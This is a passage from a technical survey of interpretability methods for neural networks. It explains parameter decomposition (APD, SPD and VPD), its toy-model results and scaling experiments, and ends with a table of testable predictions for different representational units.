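The other alternative starts from what the network does to its activations. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) argues that training writes a network's mechanisms into its weights, so researchers should look for them there. Looking at the weights also responds to the complaint that one layer's activations don't reveal how later layers use them.

Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights into parts. According to Goodfire, the parts should add up to the original model, each input should need as few parts as possible, and each part should be simple. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). APD uses gradients to estimate how much each part matters on an input, then trains the most important parts to reproduce the network's output on their own. It also penalizes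 the rank of the active parts' matrices to keep the parts simple.

Every part in APD is as large as the whole network, which makes the method expensive. It is also sensitive to its settings, as Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, point out. Their method, SPD, uses much smaller parts. For one weight matrix $W$,

$$W = \sum_c w_c r_c^\top + \Delta.$$

Part $c$ reads the input along $r_c$ and writes the result along $w_c$, and $\Delta$ is what the parts leave out. A 768 by 3,072 matrix contains about 2.4 million numbers, but each part needs only 3,840.

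A second network predicts the importance $g_c$ of each part, from 0 to 1, at every position in the text. Training then multiplies each part by a number $m_c$ between $g_c$ and 1 and checks whether the output changes. An essential part has to stay at full strength, while an unimportant part can take any strength from 0 to 1. Leaving out some auxiliary terms, the objective is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[D(f(x),\, f_m(x))\bigr] + \lambda \sum_c g_c^{\,p}, \qquad g_c \le m_c \le 1,$$

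where $f$ is the original network, $f_m$ is the network with the adjusted parts, $D$ measures the difference between their outputs, and $p$ is a positive exponent. SPD chooses the $m_c$ at random. In its successor, VPD, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, also search for the values that do the most damage.

Varying the unimportant parts rules out a trivial solution in which every input has its own part that produces the right output when all the others are off, much like a dictionary with one atom per data point. This solution fails when the other parts may also be on, because their effects add up and spoil the output.

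### What decomposition recovers in the toy model

In the 2022 toy model with three features at 120 degrees, the matrix $W$ has columns $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$, and the natural decomposition has one part per column. When only the first feature is active, the other two parts can have any strength from 0 to 1 without changing the output, because the ReLU removes their negative readouts.

The matrix has rank two, so a singular value decomposition returns only two parts, for example one for each coordinate. If $v_1$ lies along the first axis, the first feature uses one of these parts and the other two features use both. The average is 5/3 parts per feature, compared with one in the natural decomposition. The objective therefore favours three parts, which contain the three feature directions. Bushnaq and colleagues report that parameter decomposition can recover known mechanisms in toy models with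 superposition.

This test is necessary but easy, because the answer is visible in the columns of the matrix. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* disputes the interpretation of another of APD's test cases, the 50-neuron network.

The definition of "simple" also affects what the method finds. VPD adds a penalty proportional to

$$\sum_c F_c \log_2(1 + F_c),$$

where $F_c$ is the total importance of part $c$ over a batch of text, when importances are 0 or 1. This encourages VPD to separate mechanisms that happen to share a part. But consider the earlier example of a layer that computes $|x|$ with two neurons. On 100 inputs of each sign, a single part for both neurons costs about 1,530, while two separate parts cost about 1,332. VPD would then prefer to distinguish positive from negative inputs, as an SAE does, even though the next layer does not. Bushnaq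 and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principled measure of simplicity.

### How far has it been scaled?

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, less than a hundredth of the size of Llama 3.1 8B. Of the 38,912 available parts, about 10,000 stayed in use, with an average of 205 at each position in the text. When they trained versions with half to four times as many available parts, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, counted slightly differently. In transcoders (networks trained to imitate a layer), the number in use grew almost in proportion to the size of the dictionary. The count therefore converges better with VPD than with sparse dictionaries, although equal counts don't guarantee that the parts are the same.

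Some parts correspond to mechanisms that the usual division into attention heads hides. One pair of parts makes several heads attend to recent tokens, and removing the interaction between the two eliminated most of that attention in all of those heads. Both parts are important at more than 96% of positions, so a mechanism can be common even when few are in use at a time.

Keeping only the parts with nonzero importance raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the model had reached after about 12% of its training. The decomposition was also vulnerable to harmful changes in the supposedly unimportant parts. After 20 steps of searching for such changes, the divergence from the original outputs was 0.83, and after 320 steps it was 40.2. Bushnaq and colleagues think a good decomposition need not survive every attack, because an adversary can combine small amounts of interference from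 many unused parts, but they don't yet know how much robustness is enough.

They also edited a part that was active on emoticons, so that the model would continue a colon with "o". The edit worked, but conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples had fewer side effects. The researchers had chosen the task because it looked easy. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), which proposes a different method, reports that VPD's parts are uninterpretable and poor for editing in larger models.

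Parameter decomposition doesn't require activations to be sparse sums of feature directions, but it is compatible with superposition and allows a weight matrix to have more parts than rows or columns. It also still uses directions, since each small part reads from one direction and writes to another. A mechanism that uses a circular representation would need several parts, which researchers would have to group.

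### Predictions that a list of directions does not make

| Unit | Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Polytopes | Lengthening an activation vector changes its meaning where it crosses many boundaries, which one can calculate from the weights | Changes occur where there are few boundaries |
| Learned regions | A local direction has its usual effect only near its own centre | The same direction works equally well everywhere |
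| Archetypes | Steering works best at a particular point, and strengthening one archetype weakens others in its group | The effect keeps growing, or the weights vary independently |
| Parts of the weights | One can remove any combination of unimportant parts without changing the output | Some combinations change it drastically |

The scaling experiments on InceptionV1 partly contradict the prediction about polytopes, and the search for harmful changes shows that VPD's current parts only approximately satisfy the prediction made for them. A better test of archetypes would locate them first, predict the best steering strength for each starting point, and check whether the effect peaks at that strength. Finding that strong steering stops working isn't enough, because later nonlinear layers could also cause this with ordinary feature directions.

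Unfamiliar combinations would provide another test. If "rabbit" and "underwater" never occurred together in the data researchers used to fit their descriptions, separate directions or archetype groups could still describe an underwater rabbit as the sum of a "rabbit" part and an "underwater" part. A model of regions would have no centre for it and would have to represent it as an offset from another region.
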